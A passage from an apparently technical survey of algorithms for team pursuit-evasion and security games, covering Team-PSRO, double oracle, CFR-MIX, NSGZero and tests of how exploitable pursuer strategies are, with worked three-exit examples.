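| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 31 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After 31 steps, both pursuers always go to B and the evader always goes to A. Neither pursuer can gain by switching alone, so learning stops. The team started near an equilibrium worth 1/4 and ended in one worth 0.

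*Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games* (Kalogiannis, Panageas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2021) proved that several better methods fail in a similar game. It has two teams of two, so the evading side also has two players. Each player picks heads or tails. If teammates make the same choice on both teams, the teams play matching pennies for a stake of 1. If they do so on only one team, that team wins *ω* from the other, where *ω* is between 0 and 1. If they do so on neither team, nobody wins. In the only equilibrium, all four players pick heads or tails with equal probability.

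They tested four methods:

- Gradient descent-ascent works as above.
- Its optimistic version counts the latest gradient twice and subtracts the previous one, in effect predicting the next gradient.
- The extra-gradient method takes a trial step, measures the gradient there and uses it for the real step.
- Optimistic Hedge multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its predicted payoff.

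With step sizes below stated limits, all four methods fail to converge from almost every starting point (the exceptions have probability zero if the start is random). Prediction damps the circling in ordinary two-player games, but when the steps are small, this damping is weaker than the push from teammates who reinforce each other. The same reasoning applies near the even equilibrium of the penny game, so the failure occurs even with a single evader.

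In two-player zero-sum games, many learning methods reach an equilibrium only if their strategies are averaged over time, but averaging can fail when teammates learn separately. Suppose two pursuers both go to exit A in odd rounds and both go to exit B in even rounds. Averaged over time, their joint play sends both to each exit half the time. If each pursuer instead plays its own average independently, both go to a given exit only a quarter of the time. Kalogiannis and colleagues found that in a variant of their game, the averages of all four methods converged, but to points that were not equilibria.

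### Remedies for separate learners

Kalogiannis and colleagues' own remedy, KPV-GDA, gives every player a slowly moving estimate of where its strategy will end up. Each update adds a pull towards that estimate to the usual gradient step:

new *z* = *z* + *η*(gradient) + *ηK*(*z* − *θ*)

new *θ* = *θ* + *ηP*(*z* − *θ*)

Here *z* denotes the strategies, *θ* the estimates and *η* the step size. The players then adjust the results so that they remain valid probabilities. With *K* = −1.1 and *P* = 0.3, the method settled in the paper's matching-pennies test, while the other four methods did not.

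This simple form works if the players start close enough to an equilibrium and the circling is strong enough compared with the outward growth, as it is in the penny game. However, the method can settle at a bad equilibrium as well as a good one. In games where the circling is too weak, suitable matrices *K* and *P* still exist, but finding them might require knowing the equilibrium in advance.

*Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) shows a limit of learning rules with extra memory of this kind. If two players with identical payoffs and two actions each use the same rule, they cannot stabilise an isolated mixed equilibrium unless the rule's memory component is itself unstable. Two pursuers in the penny game are in this position if the evader doesn't adapt and chooses evenly between the exits. They then have no reason to stay at the mixed equilibrium, since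 going to the same exit would raise their chance of success from 1/4 to 1/2.

*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) generalizes the connection. When players learn separately, their learning is unstable at a mixed equilibrium that they could all improve on by moving together. Other mixed equilibria can be stable, meaning that learners who start nearby stay nearby, but the learners may not converge to them. If a team of pursuers leaves a poor equilibrium together, the improvement lasts only until the evader responds.

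Another remedy is to let the evader respond fully before each step by the pursuers. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* does this in its polynomial-time algorithm for approximate equilibria. In the penny game, with the same start and step size as in the table, the pursuers' probabilities come within 0.05 of 1/2 after two steps and stay there. Smaller steps bring them closer. But if both pursuers start by always going to A, the evader goes to B, both pursuers' gradients are zero, and their probabilities never change. The algorithm guarantees an approximate equilibrium, but the team's payoff there may be zero.

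In 2022, Kalogiannis and colleagues extended the same idea to chases of many rounds. *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (2024) studies how to learn equilibria in these chases. It relies on the fact that, once the pursuers' strategies are fixed, the evader's planning problem becomes simple when its strategy is described by how often it visits each position.

A general way to remove this interference seems unlikely when both sides have several members. Anagnostides and colleagues showed that finding even an approximate equilibrium in such games is PPAD-complete, so a learning rule that always reached one quickly could be used to solve every problem in PPAD quickly.

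A joint learner avoids these obstacles because the game between it and the evader has only two players. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) gives a learning method for such games. The strategies converge without averaging, even if the learners observe only the payoffs of what they play. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/4), where *T* is the number of rounds, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many rounds. The remaining difficulty is the number of joint strategies.

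### The double oracle

The double oracle method deals with that number by keeping a short list of strategies for each side and adding to it that side's best responses to the other side's current mixture. Jain and colleagues tested it in 2011 on placing police checkpoints, using maps of southern Mumbai. In their model a single planner places all the guards, so the defenders' best response is a best response for the whole team.

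The three-exit game takes five rounds if the evader starts with A and the team starts with AB, which sends the first pursuer to A and the second to B. The numbers in brackets are capture probabilities.

| Round | Team's list | Evader's list | Value of the small game | Team's best response | Evader's best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB | A | 1 | AB (1) | C (0) |
| 2 | AB | A, C | 0 | AC (1) | C (0) |
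| 3 | AB, AC | A, C | 1 | AC (1) | B (0) |
| 4 | AB, AC | A, B, C | 1/2 | BC (1) | B or C (1/2) |
| 5 | AB, AC, BC | A, B, C | 2/3 | any pair (2/3) | any exit (2/3) |

In round 3, the team always plays AC, which catches every evader on the list but never one who goes to B. By round 5, the team plays each of the three pairs with equal probability. Neither side can improve on 2/3, so the method stops.

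When the double oracle stops, each side's strategy is a best response among all strategies, so the two form an equilibrium of the full game. It has to stop eventually because there are finitely many strategies to add. Until then, the best responses bound the value of the game. The team's payoff when it best responds to the evader's current mixture is an upper bound, and its payoff when the evader best responds to the team's current mixture is a lower bound. In round 4, for example, the value must lie between 1/2 and 1.

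These bounds make it possible to stop early with a known error. On a densely connected test graph with 50 vertices and two guards, Jain and colleagues came within 1% of the largest possible payoff after about 210 rounds, while the exact solution took 310.

Most of the computing time is spent finding best responses. The defenders' best response is found with an integer program that has a yes-or-no variable for each road. The program chooses which roads to guard to prevent the most expected damage, counting a listed path as blocked only if it contains a guarded road. On a map of southern Mumbai with 252 vertices, the whole calculation took 17 seconds for one guard and about nine and a half hours for four. With four guards, there were about ten billion placements and at least a trillion paths, too many for a payoff table.

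The lists can stay short because good strategies often use few plans. Černý and colleagues, who use a similar method on street and park maps, found that equilibria put positive probability on only a tiny share of the possible paths. But in some games, the double oracle has to add every joint plan before it stops.

### From PSRO to Team-PSRO

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, replace the exact search with reinforcement learning:

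1. Start with one strategy for each side, usually an untrained neural network.
2. Play every listed strategy of one side against every listed strategy of the other many times, and put the average payoffs in a table.
3. Solve this table as a two-player zero-sum game, which gives a mixture for each side.
4. Train a new strategy for each side against the other side's mixture, and add it to the list.
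5. Repeat from step 2 until the new strategies bring almost no gain.

With exact best responses and exact payoffs, PSRO is the double oracle and has the same guarantee. For a team, the guarantee holds only if step 4 trains the pursuers together. If each pursuer learns separately, the method can stop at an equilibrium that the team could improve on by changing strategies together.

In Team-PSRO, each new entry on the team's list is a set of strategies, one per pursuer, trained together. Before a chase, the pursuers pick a set by a shared random draw, and each then follows its own strategy without further communication. McAleer and colleagues prove that this process ends in a TMECor if the team best responses are exact.

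If the learned responses are only within *ε* of the best, the result is an approximate TMECor. Suppose training stops when the small game has value *v* and neither side's learned response does better. The evader's true best response can then push the team at most *ε* below *v*, and no team strategy can win more than *v* + *ε* against the evader's mixture. The team therefore falls at most 2*ε* short of the optimum, which is four percentage points when *ε* is 0.02.

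In practice, *ε* is usually unknown. Computing an exact team best response is NP-hard if the pursuers see different things, and McAleer and colleagues report that the best exact methods work only for games with a few tens of thousands of possible endings. They therefore measure exploitability by how much the learned responses gain. A learned response never does better than a true best response, so this measure can only understate exploitability. The double oracle's bounds also become unreliable, because weak responses on both sides make the gap look too small.

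In the penny game, this error can reach its maximum. If the team's list contains only "both to A" and the evader's list contains both exits, the evader chooses B and the value is 0. The exact team best response is "both to B", which wins every time against B. Adding it lets the team mix the two plans and guarantee 1/2. But a learner that changes one pursuer at a time finds no gain, so training stops. The measured exploitability is 0, although a joint switch would raise the team's payoff from 0 to 1. Learning separately therefore causes the failure that Team-PSRO was designed to avoid, this time within the best-response computation.

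McAleer and colleagues train their team responses with MAPPO, a reinforcement learning method with a centralised critic. The teammates share one neural network, which stabilises training. But if they have the same information and the network receives no label for the pursuer it is controlling, they face the same limit as identical police cars without call signs. Their best response to a uniformly random evader in the three-exit game then succeeds with probability at most 5/9 instead of 2/3.

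### Changing teammates in turn

*Leveraging Team Correlation for Approximating Equilibrium in Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (2024) instead has teammates update one after another, each taking account of the changes already made. The gain from a joint change is then the sum of the gains at each stage. In the three-exit game, suppose every player starts by choosing an exit uniformly at random. If the first pursuer switches to always going to A, the team's chance of catching the uniform evader stays at 5/9. The second pursuer can then raise it to 2/3 by always going to B.

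This procedure guarantees that the team's reward never falls from one update to the next, but not that the team finds the best response. Suppose capture requires both pursuers to be at the evader's location together. Both are at A, and the evader goes to A with probability 0.1 and to B with probability 0.9. If either pursuer moved to B alone, the chance of capture would drop from 0.1 to 0, so neither moves, even though moving together would raise it to 0.9.

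The team can also get more from each training run by recombining the results. Mix-and-match, a variant of Team-PSRO, lets the team combine one pursuer's strategy from one set with another pursuer's strategy from a different set. In round 2 of the three-exit example, BC is as good a response as AC. If the team adds BC to AB, it can combine the first pursuer's A from AB with the second pursuer's C from BC to get AC without further training, so the method finishes a round earlier.

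The number of combinations grows quickly. With four pursuers and ten sets, there are 10,000 to evaluate instead of ten. In small card and dice games, McAleer and colleagues found that mix-and-match needed fewer best responses but took longer overall, because exact best responses were quick to compute. In a football simulation, where training took most of the time, the time spent evaluating the extra combinations was negligible.

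### Self-play and the evidence from large games

The usual alternative for large games is self-play, in which each side keeps training against the other's latest version. *Fictitious Cross-play* (Xu, Liang and Yu, 2023) gives a simple team game where self-play is highly likely to miss the global Nash equilibrium, a pair of team strategies that neither team can improve on, even by changing all its members' strategies together. Self-play has still produced strong teams in complex video games, so McAleer and colleagues compared against it in football.

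Both versions of Team-PSRO beat self-play there in rating, goal difference against the game's built-in opponent, and results between the two populations of strategies. Mix-and-match did best. All the methods used MAPPO with a centralised critic, so the advantage came from training against a mixture of opponents instead of only the latest one. The game was too large to compute an exact best response, so the results show better play against the tested opponents but not how exploitable the teams were.

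Later comparisons suggest that the quality of the learned response matters a lot. *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* describes plain PSRO as infeasible for large teams and proposes H-PSRO, a version for teammates with different roles. The table shows the win rates reported on the paper's project page for H-PSRO and Team-PSRO against teams trained by three cooperative learning methods. HAPPO updates teammates in turn, and MAT generates their actions one after another.

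| Opponent | Team-PSRO | H-PSRO |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 95% | 100% |
| MAT | 20% | 59% |
| HAPPO | 10% | 85% |

Team-PSRO did well against MAPPO, the method it uses to compute its own best responses, and badly against the other two. A population trained only against responses that MAPPO can find may be weak against teams that coordinate in ways MAPPO does not find.

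## Algorithms for large pursuit graphs

A learning algorithm that uses a neural network does not have to list every position on a large road network, because the neural network can generalise between similar positions. The number of joint moves is still a problem. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Solving Large-Scale Extensive-Form Network Security Games via Neural Fictitious Self-Play*, point out that four pursuers on a network of 100 vertices have 100⁴, or 100 million, combinations of destinations. No practical neural network can have one output for each. Every algorithm for large pursuit graphs therefore needs a more compact description of the team's joint move, and the description chosen limits how well the pursuers can coordinate.

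A product strategy is compact because it consists only of each pursuer's own probabilities, but it cannot reproduce the best joint strategy of the three-exit game. Suppose the team wants to play AB, AC and BC with probability 1/3 each, where the first letter is the first pursuer's exit. If each pursuer chooses independently, using its own exit frequencies from this mix, both sometimes go to B, as the table shows.

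| Exits | Equal mix | Product of the same frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| A and C | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| B and C | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| Both B | 0 | 1/9 |

The probability of capture at B falls from 2/3 to 5/9. Even the best product strategy guarantees only 0.618.

Choosing moves in sequence solves this problem. The probability of a joint move becomes

*π*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₘ) = *π*(*a*₁) × *π*(*a*₂ | *a*₁) × … × *π*(*a*ₘ | *a*₁, …, *a*ₘ₋₁)

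In the three-exit game, the first pursuer goes to A with probability 2/3 and to B with probability 1/3. If the draw is A, the second pursuer chooses evenly between B and C. If it is B, the second pursuer goes to C. The team then covers each pair of exits with probability 1/3, which is the equal mix.

### Separate regrets, joint scores and tree search

In *GraphChase*, Zhuang and colleagues trace the learning methods of 2021 to 2024 to three general frameworks: counterfactual regret minimisation, neural fictitious self-play and PSRO.

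Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CFR-MIX*, use regret minimisation to learn a product strategy. The regret of a move is the total amount the team would have gained in past rounds by making that move instead of following its strategy. Regret matching gives each move a probability proportional to its regret and ignores moves with negative regret. Eight pursuers with ten moves each have 100 million joint moves, too many for a table of regrets. CFR-MIX therefore assumes that joint regrets are products of individual ones:

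*R*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₘ) = *R*₁(*a*₁) × … × *R*ₘ(*a*ₘ)

Suppose one pursuer's regrets for two moves are 2 and 1, and another's are 3 and 1. Multiplying them gives joint regrets of 6, 2, 3 and 1, so regret matching plays the pair of first moves with probability 6/12. This equals 2/3 × 3/4, the probability that the pursuers would choose that pair independently. The eight pursuers therefore need only 80 individual regrets.

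A neural network estimates these regrets from the team's shared information, the pursuer's own observation and its available moves. During training, a final layer multiplies the estimates, and the network learns to make their product match the joint regrets from sampled games. A separate network learns the pursuers' average strategies over all rounds.

Real joint regrets may not factor in this way. Suppose capture needs both pursuers at the same exit, and the regrets are 1 for "both to A", 1 for "both to B" and 0 for splitting up. "Always both to A" and "each chooses evenly" are equally good approximations by squared error, but the first is worth 0 against an evader's best response and the second is worth 1/4.

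Li and colleagues describe their target as a special team-maxmin equilibrium, but their regret bound does not guarantee that the method finds one. The bound assumes that the joint regrets factor exactly. It also applies to the strategies used during training, whereas the final strategy combines each pursuer's separately averaged strategy. Pursuers who played AB, AC and BC equally often in training would end up with the product strategy in the table above, which is worth 5/9 instead of the team-maxmin value of 0.618.

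NSG-NFSP, the method of Xue and colleagues, avoids this by averaging over whole joint moves. In fictitious self-play, each side learns a best response to the other's average past behaviour. The pursuers' networks take as input the evader's route so far, the pursuers' locations and one legal joint move. One network estimates the move's payoff, *Q*(*s*, *a*), and another gives its probability in the average strategy, *Π*(*a* | *s*). Their losses, averaged over stored moves, are

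best response: (*r* + max over *a*′ of *Q*′(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*))²

average strategy: −log *Π*(*a* | *s*)

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next state, and *Q*′ is an older copy of the payoff network, used to keep the training target steady.

The method targets a Nash equilibrium between the evader and a single controller of all the pursuers, and it can represent the equal mix of exits. It scores only legal moves, so if four pursuers each have four neighbouring vertices to choose from, it scores 256 joint moves instead of 100 million. But eight such pursuers would have 65,536 legal joint moves, so the method still becomes impractical for large teams.

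An evader that learns one step at a time spends many training games on routes that never reach an exit, so the pursuers practise against a weak opponent. Xue and colleagues therefore let the evader choose a whole route, or just a starting point and an exit, based on the average results of recent games. Choosing only the two endpoints is easier to learn, but it may expose the pursuers to fewer detours.

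Xue, An and Yeo (2022), in *NSGZero*, object that NSG-NFSP learns the effects of moves from scratch. Once the pursuers have chosen their destinations, only the evader's next location is unknown. NSGZero uses this to plan ahead with a tree search guided by three networks. One predicts the evader's next move, one estimates the value of a position, and one suggests moves for each pursuer. In a simulated chase, each pursuer picks the move *a* with the highest score:

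*Q*(*a*) + *C* · *P*(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*))

*Q*(*a*) is the move's average result so far, *P*(*a*) its suggested probability, *N*(*a*) the number of times the pursuer has tried it, and *N* the total number of tries. *C* controls how much the search explores. Suppose *C* is 1 and both available moves have a suggested probability of 0.5. A move tried 15 times with an average of 0.6 scores 0.725, while a move tried once with an average of 0.5 scores 1.5. The search therefore tries the second move next.

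When a simulation reaches a new position, the search uses the value network's estimate instead of simulating further. After many simulations, each pursuer draws its real move independently, favouring the moves it tried most often. The suggestion network then learns from these choices, and the value network learns from the discounted outcomes of real games.

NSGZero can handle more pursuers than NSG-NFSP because it never lists joint moves, but it is again limited to product strategies. If the simulations try AB, AC and BC equally often, the pursuers' independent draws can again send both to B. The stated aim is the best worst-case payoff, but each search plans against the evader behavior that its network predicts. An evader who behaves differently may escape through an exit that the search rated as safe.

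### Starting from a pretrained strategy

PSRO trains a new response for each side in every round, which is slow if the pursuers start from scratch. As Kumar and colleagues describe it, pretrained PSRO first trains the pursuers on several related tasks and uses the result as a starting point. It computes the team's responses with MAPPO, so the pursuers choose their moves separately within each listed strategy. They can still coordinate through a shared draw from the list, as in Team-PSRO.

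*Grasper* (2024) adds a way to generate a different starting strategy for each game. It works in three steps:

1. A graph neural network turns the map and the initial conditions into a list of numbers that summarises the game.
2. A hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network, combines this summary with the time limit to produce the pursuers' initial strategy.
3. PSRO uses that strategy as the starting point each time it trains a new pursuer response.

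If the exits move from the north of a town to the south, the hypernetwork can produce different weights without new pretraining. The target is still PSRO's approximate Nash equilibrium, and the quality of the final strategies depends on the quality of the trained responses.

Lu and colleagues point out that Grasper's training requires the evader to follow a shortest path to its chosen exit, so the method does not apply to games without exits and may leave pursuers unprepared for an evader who takes a detour. They add that the pretrained strategy may no longer be a good starting point if the road network changes a lot.

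### Training across maps against equilibrium opponents

Equilibrium Policy Generalization, which Lu and colleagues published in November 2025, aims to produce a network that can play on a new map without further training. The training set contains 152 graphs made from 76 generated maps. For each graph, an exact or approximate solver computes strategies for both sides. The pursuers' network trains against the solver's evader and also learns to imitate the solver's pursuers.

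The method builds on soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains one network to choose moves and another, the critic, to predict their payoffs. It minimises the average over positions *s* and moves *a* of

−*β* log *π*(*a*\* | *s*) + *α* log *π*(*a* | *s*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

The first term penalises giving a low probability to *a*\*, the solver's move. The second rewards randomness, and the third rewards moves with a high predicted payoff. Lu and colleagues set *β* to 0.1, the reward for capture to 30 and the discount factor to 0.99. If the network gives the solver's move a probability of 5%, the first term is 0.30. Delaying a capture from the fifth step to the sixth reduces the discounted reward by about the same amount, 0.29, so imitation matters but does not outweigh the payoff.

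Lu and colleagues argue that a robust strategy must do well against equilibrium opponents on every map, so training against them rules out weak strategies. But doing well against equilibrium opponents is necessary for robustness, not sufficient. In the three-exit game, pursuers who always go to A and B do as well as possible against the equilibrium evader but never catch an evader who goes to C. The imitation term can correct this only if the solver's strategy is hard to exploit.

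Lu and colleagues describe each vertex by its shortest-path distance to every player and exit, so that the network does not depend on a particular map. When a road closes, the program only has to recalculate these distances. The network chooses the pursuers' moves one at a time, updating the position after each. Its final layer assigns a probability to each available move, so it can handle crossings with any number of roads.

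The sequence can represent any joint strategy as long as the pursuers stand on different vertices. If two share a vertex, the network may receive the same input for both of their turns. Suppose the strategy is for both to stay with probability 1/2 and for both to leave otherwise. If the first stays, the input does not change, so the second also stays with probability only 1/2, and they both stay a quarter of the time instead of half.

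The critic may be a larger obstacle for teams of more than three. For such teams, Lu and colleagues estimate the payoff of a joint move as a sum:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*₁) + … + *Q*(*s*, *a*ₘ)

A critic that sums one term per pursuer cannot represent the fact that a second pursuer at the same exit adds nothing. This matters even with two pursuers in the three-exit game. Against a uniform evader, they succeed with probability 2/3 if they go to different exits and 1/3 if they go to the same one, but the best-fitting sum gives 5/9 in both cases. The network can produce moves that depend on one another, but such a critic does not reward it for doing so here, so it must learn this by imitation.

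The solver also needs shortcuts for large teams, because a full solution for six pursuers on 500 vertices would have to cover 500⁷, or about 8 × 10¹⁸, positions. On maps without exits, Lu and colleagues divide the pursuers into groups of two or three, and each group follows the exact solution for its size. The solution for a pair covers 125 million positions. But each group ignores the others, so two groups may close off the same street and leave another open.

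The evader does not know how the pursuers are grouped, so for every possible grouping it finds the number of steps the slowest group needs to catch it. It then assumes the grouping for which this number is smallest and runs from the slowest group in it. For example, four pursuers can form two pairs in three ways. If the pairs need 4 and 9 steps in the first grouping, 6 and 7 in the second, and 5 and 8 in the third, the evader assumes the second grouping and runs from the pair that needs 7.

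On maps with exits, the solver is a heuristic that assigns pursuers to exits. A pursuer can block an exit if it is at least as close to it as the evader is. The heuristic finds the largest number *k* such that different pursuers can block the *k* exits nearest the evader, and sends those pursuers there. Consider two pursuers and these distances:

| Exit | Evader | Pursuer 1 | Pursuer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
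| A | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 5 |

Pursuer 1 is closest to A, but if it goes there, nobody can block B in time. The heuristic therefore sends pursuer 2 to A and pursuer 1 to B. It repeats the calculation at every step, so the assignment can change as the evader moves. The evader runs to the nearest exit that no pursuer can block or, if there is none, to the nearest unoccupied exit. The calculation takes time polynomial in the number of pursuers, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the strategy can be exploited in some constructed cases.

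The intended solution concept is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which one player controls the whole team. The solver finds this equilibrium exactly only when the team is small, the map has no exits, and a pure equilibrium exists. The method also assumes that both sides see the full position, and Lu and colleagues leave open whether their solvers would still help with training without that assumption.

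### Building a one-shot action step by step

Tree-based stochastic optimisation, also from November 2025, applies sequential choice to one-shot interdiction. Zhuang and colleagues represent the defenders' joint action as a path through a decision tree, where each defender chooses an edge given the previous defenders' choices. The evader's route is a path through another tree, with one vertex added at a time. A neural network supplies the probabilities at each branch, so the program never builds either tree in full. Two defenders with 150 possible edges each have 22,500 joint actions, but the network only chooses among 150 edges twice.

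The method does not compute best responses. It relies on the fact that, in an equilibrium where a player uses every action, all of that player's actions must do equally well. To make sure that such an equilibrium exists, Zhuang and colleagues add a small bonus for randomness, with weight *τ*. Let *x*ₖ be the probability of action *k*, and *u*ₖ its expected payoff against the opponent's current strategy. The method calculates

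*f*ₖ = *τ* log *x*ₖ − *u*ₖ and *g*ₖ = *f*ₖ − (the average of *f* over the player's actions)

The loss is the sum of *g*ₖ*x*ₖ over both players' actions. Training treats *g*ₖ as a constant, so it lowers the probability of an action with positive *g*ₖ and raises that of an action with negative *g*ₖ. In the two-exit game, suppose the pursuer chooses each exit with probability 0.5 and the evader goes to B with probability 0.6. The pursuer's expected payoff is 0.4 for going to A and 0.6 for going to B, so *g* is 0.1 for A and −0.1 for B, and training raises the pursuer's probability of going to B.

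This is close to gradient descent-ascent, and the bonus for randomness helps damp the circling that can occur with that method. The bonus also moves the equilibrium slightly, so Zhuang and colleagues reduce *τ* during training.

In the tree, *x*ₖ is the product of the branch probabilities along the path to action *k*. The gradient for a branch is the sum of *g*ₖ over all actions that use it, each weighted by the other branch probabilities on its path. Zhuang and colleagues prove that all branch gradients are zero exactly when every *g*ₖ is zero. The proof requires every action to have positive probability, and small probabilities slow learning. If the first defender chooses an edge 1% of the time, the gradients for the second defender's choices after it are a hundredth of what they would be if the first defender always chose that edge.

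A related problem arises when one action becomes almost certain. The output layer's response to new evidence is proportional to *x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the action's probability. This factor is 0.25 at *x* = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at *x* = 0.99, so an action that happens to do well early on can become very hard to unlearn.

Zhuang and colleagues address this with sample-and-prune. The program draws an action, removes it from the options, draws another, and learns only from the second draw. If one action has probability 0.99, about 99% of updates go to other actions. On average, this multiplies each *g*ₖ by 1 − *x*ₖ, the probability that the first draw did not remove action *k*. The points where every *g*ₖ is zero stay the same, but training follows a different path, and the argument does not prove that it reaches one of those points.

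The target is a Nash equilibrium between a coordinated team and the evader, and the tree can represent the equal mix of exits. If the defenders learn as separate players, their equal payoffs guarantee only an ordinary Nash equilibrium, such as uniform play in the three-exit game. The method applies only to one-shot games, where the defenders cannot react to the evader's progress.

### Searching with small games already solved

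Kumar and colleagues introduced primitive-guided tree search in July 2026. It does not train a neural network. Before the chase, it computes exact strategies and values for one pursuer against one evader and for two against one on the same map. During the chase, it uses them to plan for the whole team, looking at most four moves ahead:

1. For each evader, find the nearest three or four pursuers. Sample moves from the exact solutions for each of these pursuers alone and for each pair.
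2. Use these samples to make a short list of joint moves for each side, and add some shortest-path and random moves.
3. Create a new position for every combination of listed moves, and estimate its value from the solved games.
4. Simulate play through the resulting tree up to 2,000 times, updating the estimates after each simulation, and then choose the real move.

Four pursuers with five moves each have 625 joint moves, but the nearest four provide only ten local samples, four from single pursuers and six from pairs. Using the short list saves computation but may leave out a necessary move. In the three-exit game, a team that considers only AB and AC can guarantee only 1/2 instead of 2/3. Leaving out one of the evader's good moves has the opposite effect, making the team's position look safer than it is.

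The value estimate for a new position *s* is

*V*(*s*) = Σ *V*₂(pair, evader) + Σ *V*₁(pursuer, evader)

*V*₂ and *V*₁ are the exact values of the small games, and the sums run over an assignment of pursuers to evaders. The method assigns pairs of pursuers first because they can trap an evader in ways that a single pursuer cannot. With several evaders, a fast approximation may assign the same pursuer to two pairs and so count it twice.

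With one evader and at least two pursuers, these rules estimate the team's value as that of its best pair, which can be too low for a larger team. In the three-exit game, with payoffs of +1 for capture and −1 for escape, a third pursuer makes capture certain and raises the value from the best pair's 1/3 to 1. The search would reveal this difference here because capture is one move away, but it could miss it if the exits lay beyond the search depth.

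Kumar and colleagues test two rules for choosing moves within the tree. Regret matching learns a probability for each listed joint move and finally draws from the average of these probabilities. The alternative, decoupled UCT, lets each side choose the joint move with the best sum of average payoff and an exploration bonus. For the team, this sum is

average payoff + *C* √(ln *N* / *N*(*a*))

where *N* counts visits to the position and *N*(*a*) counts uses of the move. At the end, decoupled UCT picks the single joint move with the best average. Both rules can coordinate the pursuers because they work with joint moves, but only regret matching deliberately produces a mixed strategy. In the three-exit game, decoupled UCT would settle on one pair of exits, and an evader who could predict the choice would escape.

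Both versions are meant to approximate the Nash equilibrium of the game in which one player controls the team. The short lists, the value estimates and the limited depth all introduce errors, so the solution to the full game is not exact, even though the small games are solved exactly.

### What each shortcut costs

A larger version of the three-exit game allows a direct comparison of the shortcuts. Four pursuers and one evader each choose one of five exits simultaneously, and any pursuer who chooses the evader's exit captures it. The team's best joint strategy leaves one random exit open and succeeds with probability 0.8.

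| How the pursuers choose | Guaranteed capture probability |
|---|---|
| In sequence, with a shared draw | 0.8 |
| From a list with four of the five useful joint moves | 0.75 |
| Independently, with one private exit each and one exit shared by all | 0.724 |
| In two pairs, each using an optimal strategy for two pursuers | 0.64 |
| By a fixed assignment to exits | 0 |

Sequential choice loses nothing in principle, but the team has to learn the right probabilities and share its draws. Using a short list of combinations loses little if the list contains most of the useful ones, but much more if it contains only one or two.

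Grouping does worse here than well-planned independent play. Each pair covers any given exit with probability 2/5, so two pairs that choose independently both miss it with probability (3/5)², or 0.36. Pursuers with private exits waste fewer moves because they can only meet at the shared exit. But grouping requires no new plan for the larger team, whereas someone has to find the private-exit strategy and assign the roles.

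The fixed assignment fails because the evader can learn which exit the pursuers leave open. Breaking ties at random with a shared draw would bring it up to 0.8. In a longer chase, the pursuers may not need randomness if they can see which way the evader turns and change the assignment in time.

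## How well pursuit strategies hold up against a capable evader

On a large map, researchers can rarely calculate what a pursuit strategy guarantees, so they test it against particular evaders. The choice of evader can greatly affect the result. In one experiment by Kumar and colleagues, the same pursuers succeed 98% of the time against evaders who take the shortest route to an exit, but almost never against an evader who takes a well-chosen detour.

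### Four tests

| Test | What the evader does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | Anything, including reacting to the pursuers | Value of the game minus the capture probability against the best such evader |
| Worst fixed path | Picks a route in advance and follows it whatever happens | Lowest capture probability over all routes that reach an exit in time |
| Pseudo worst case | Follows a randomly sampled route | Average over the sampled routes to each exit, then the lowest of these averages |
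| Worst shortest path | Follows a shortest route to some exit | Lowest capture probability over the exits |

A reacting evader can follow any fixed path, including any of the shortest paths, so the capture probability against the best reacting evader is never higher than the worst-path score. Apart from sampling error, the other two scores are never lower than the worst-path score, so they may overstate how well the pursuers do against such an evader but never understate it.

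Suppose ten routes lead to the only exit and the pursuers always block the same nine. The worst-path score is 0, but the average over all ten routes is 0.9. If a tester samples five routes at random, the sample misses the open route half the time, and the worst-path score is then 1.

Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Urban Network Security Games*, define both the worst-path score and the pseudo worst case for their platform GraphChase. Their main experiments report the pseudo worst case because listing every path takes too long on large maps. They abbreviate the pseudo worst case to WCU (worst-case utility), an abbreviation that Kumar and colleagues use for the worst fixed path.

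Computing exploitability also requires the value of the game, which is unknown for most maps. Without it, we can't tell whether a capture rate of 0.2 reflects poor play or is the best the pursuers can achieve.

For one-shot interdiction, Zhuang and colleagues use the duality gap, which is the sum of what each side could gain by switching to a best response. The gap is zero only at an equilibrium, but it combines both sides' mistakes in one number. In the three-exit game, if the team draws its pairs of exits optimally but the evader always goes to A, the gap is still 1/3, because the team could raise its success rate from 2/3 to 1.

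### Why it pays to react

In one example, a map has two exits, A and B, and the evader starts at S and must pass through a crossing M to reach either. One pursuer starts at C, which is next to both exits but not to M. The players see each other, and the pursuer wins if the evader is still on the map after two steps.

Suppose the pursuer goes to a random exit on the first step and stays there. It catches an evader on a fixed path half the time, so its worst-path score is 1/2. But an evader who can see from M which exit the pursuer has taken goes to the other one and always escapes. The pursuer should instead wait at C for one step and choose an exit at the same moment as the evader. This strategy has the same worst-path score, but it also succeeds half the time against an evader who reacts.

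If the chase lasts three steps, the worst-path test can rank strategies in the wrong order. The evader can now wait at M to see what the pursuer does. The pursuer's best strategy is to wait at C on the first step. On the second step, it waits again with probability 1/2 or moves to one of the two exits, with probability 1/4 for each. If it is still at C on the last step, it picks an exit at random.

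| Pursuer's strategy in the three-step chase | Worst fixed path | Best reacting evader |
|---|---|---|
| Go to a random exit at once and stay | 1/2 | 0 |
| Wait one step, then go to a random exit and stay | 1/2 | 0 |
| Best strategy | 1/4 | 1/4 |

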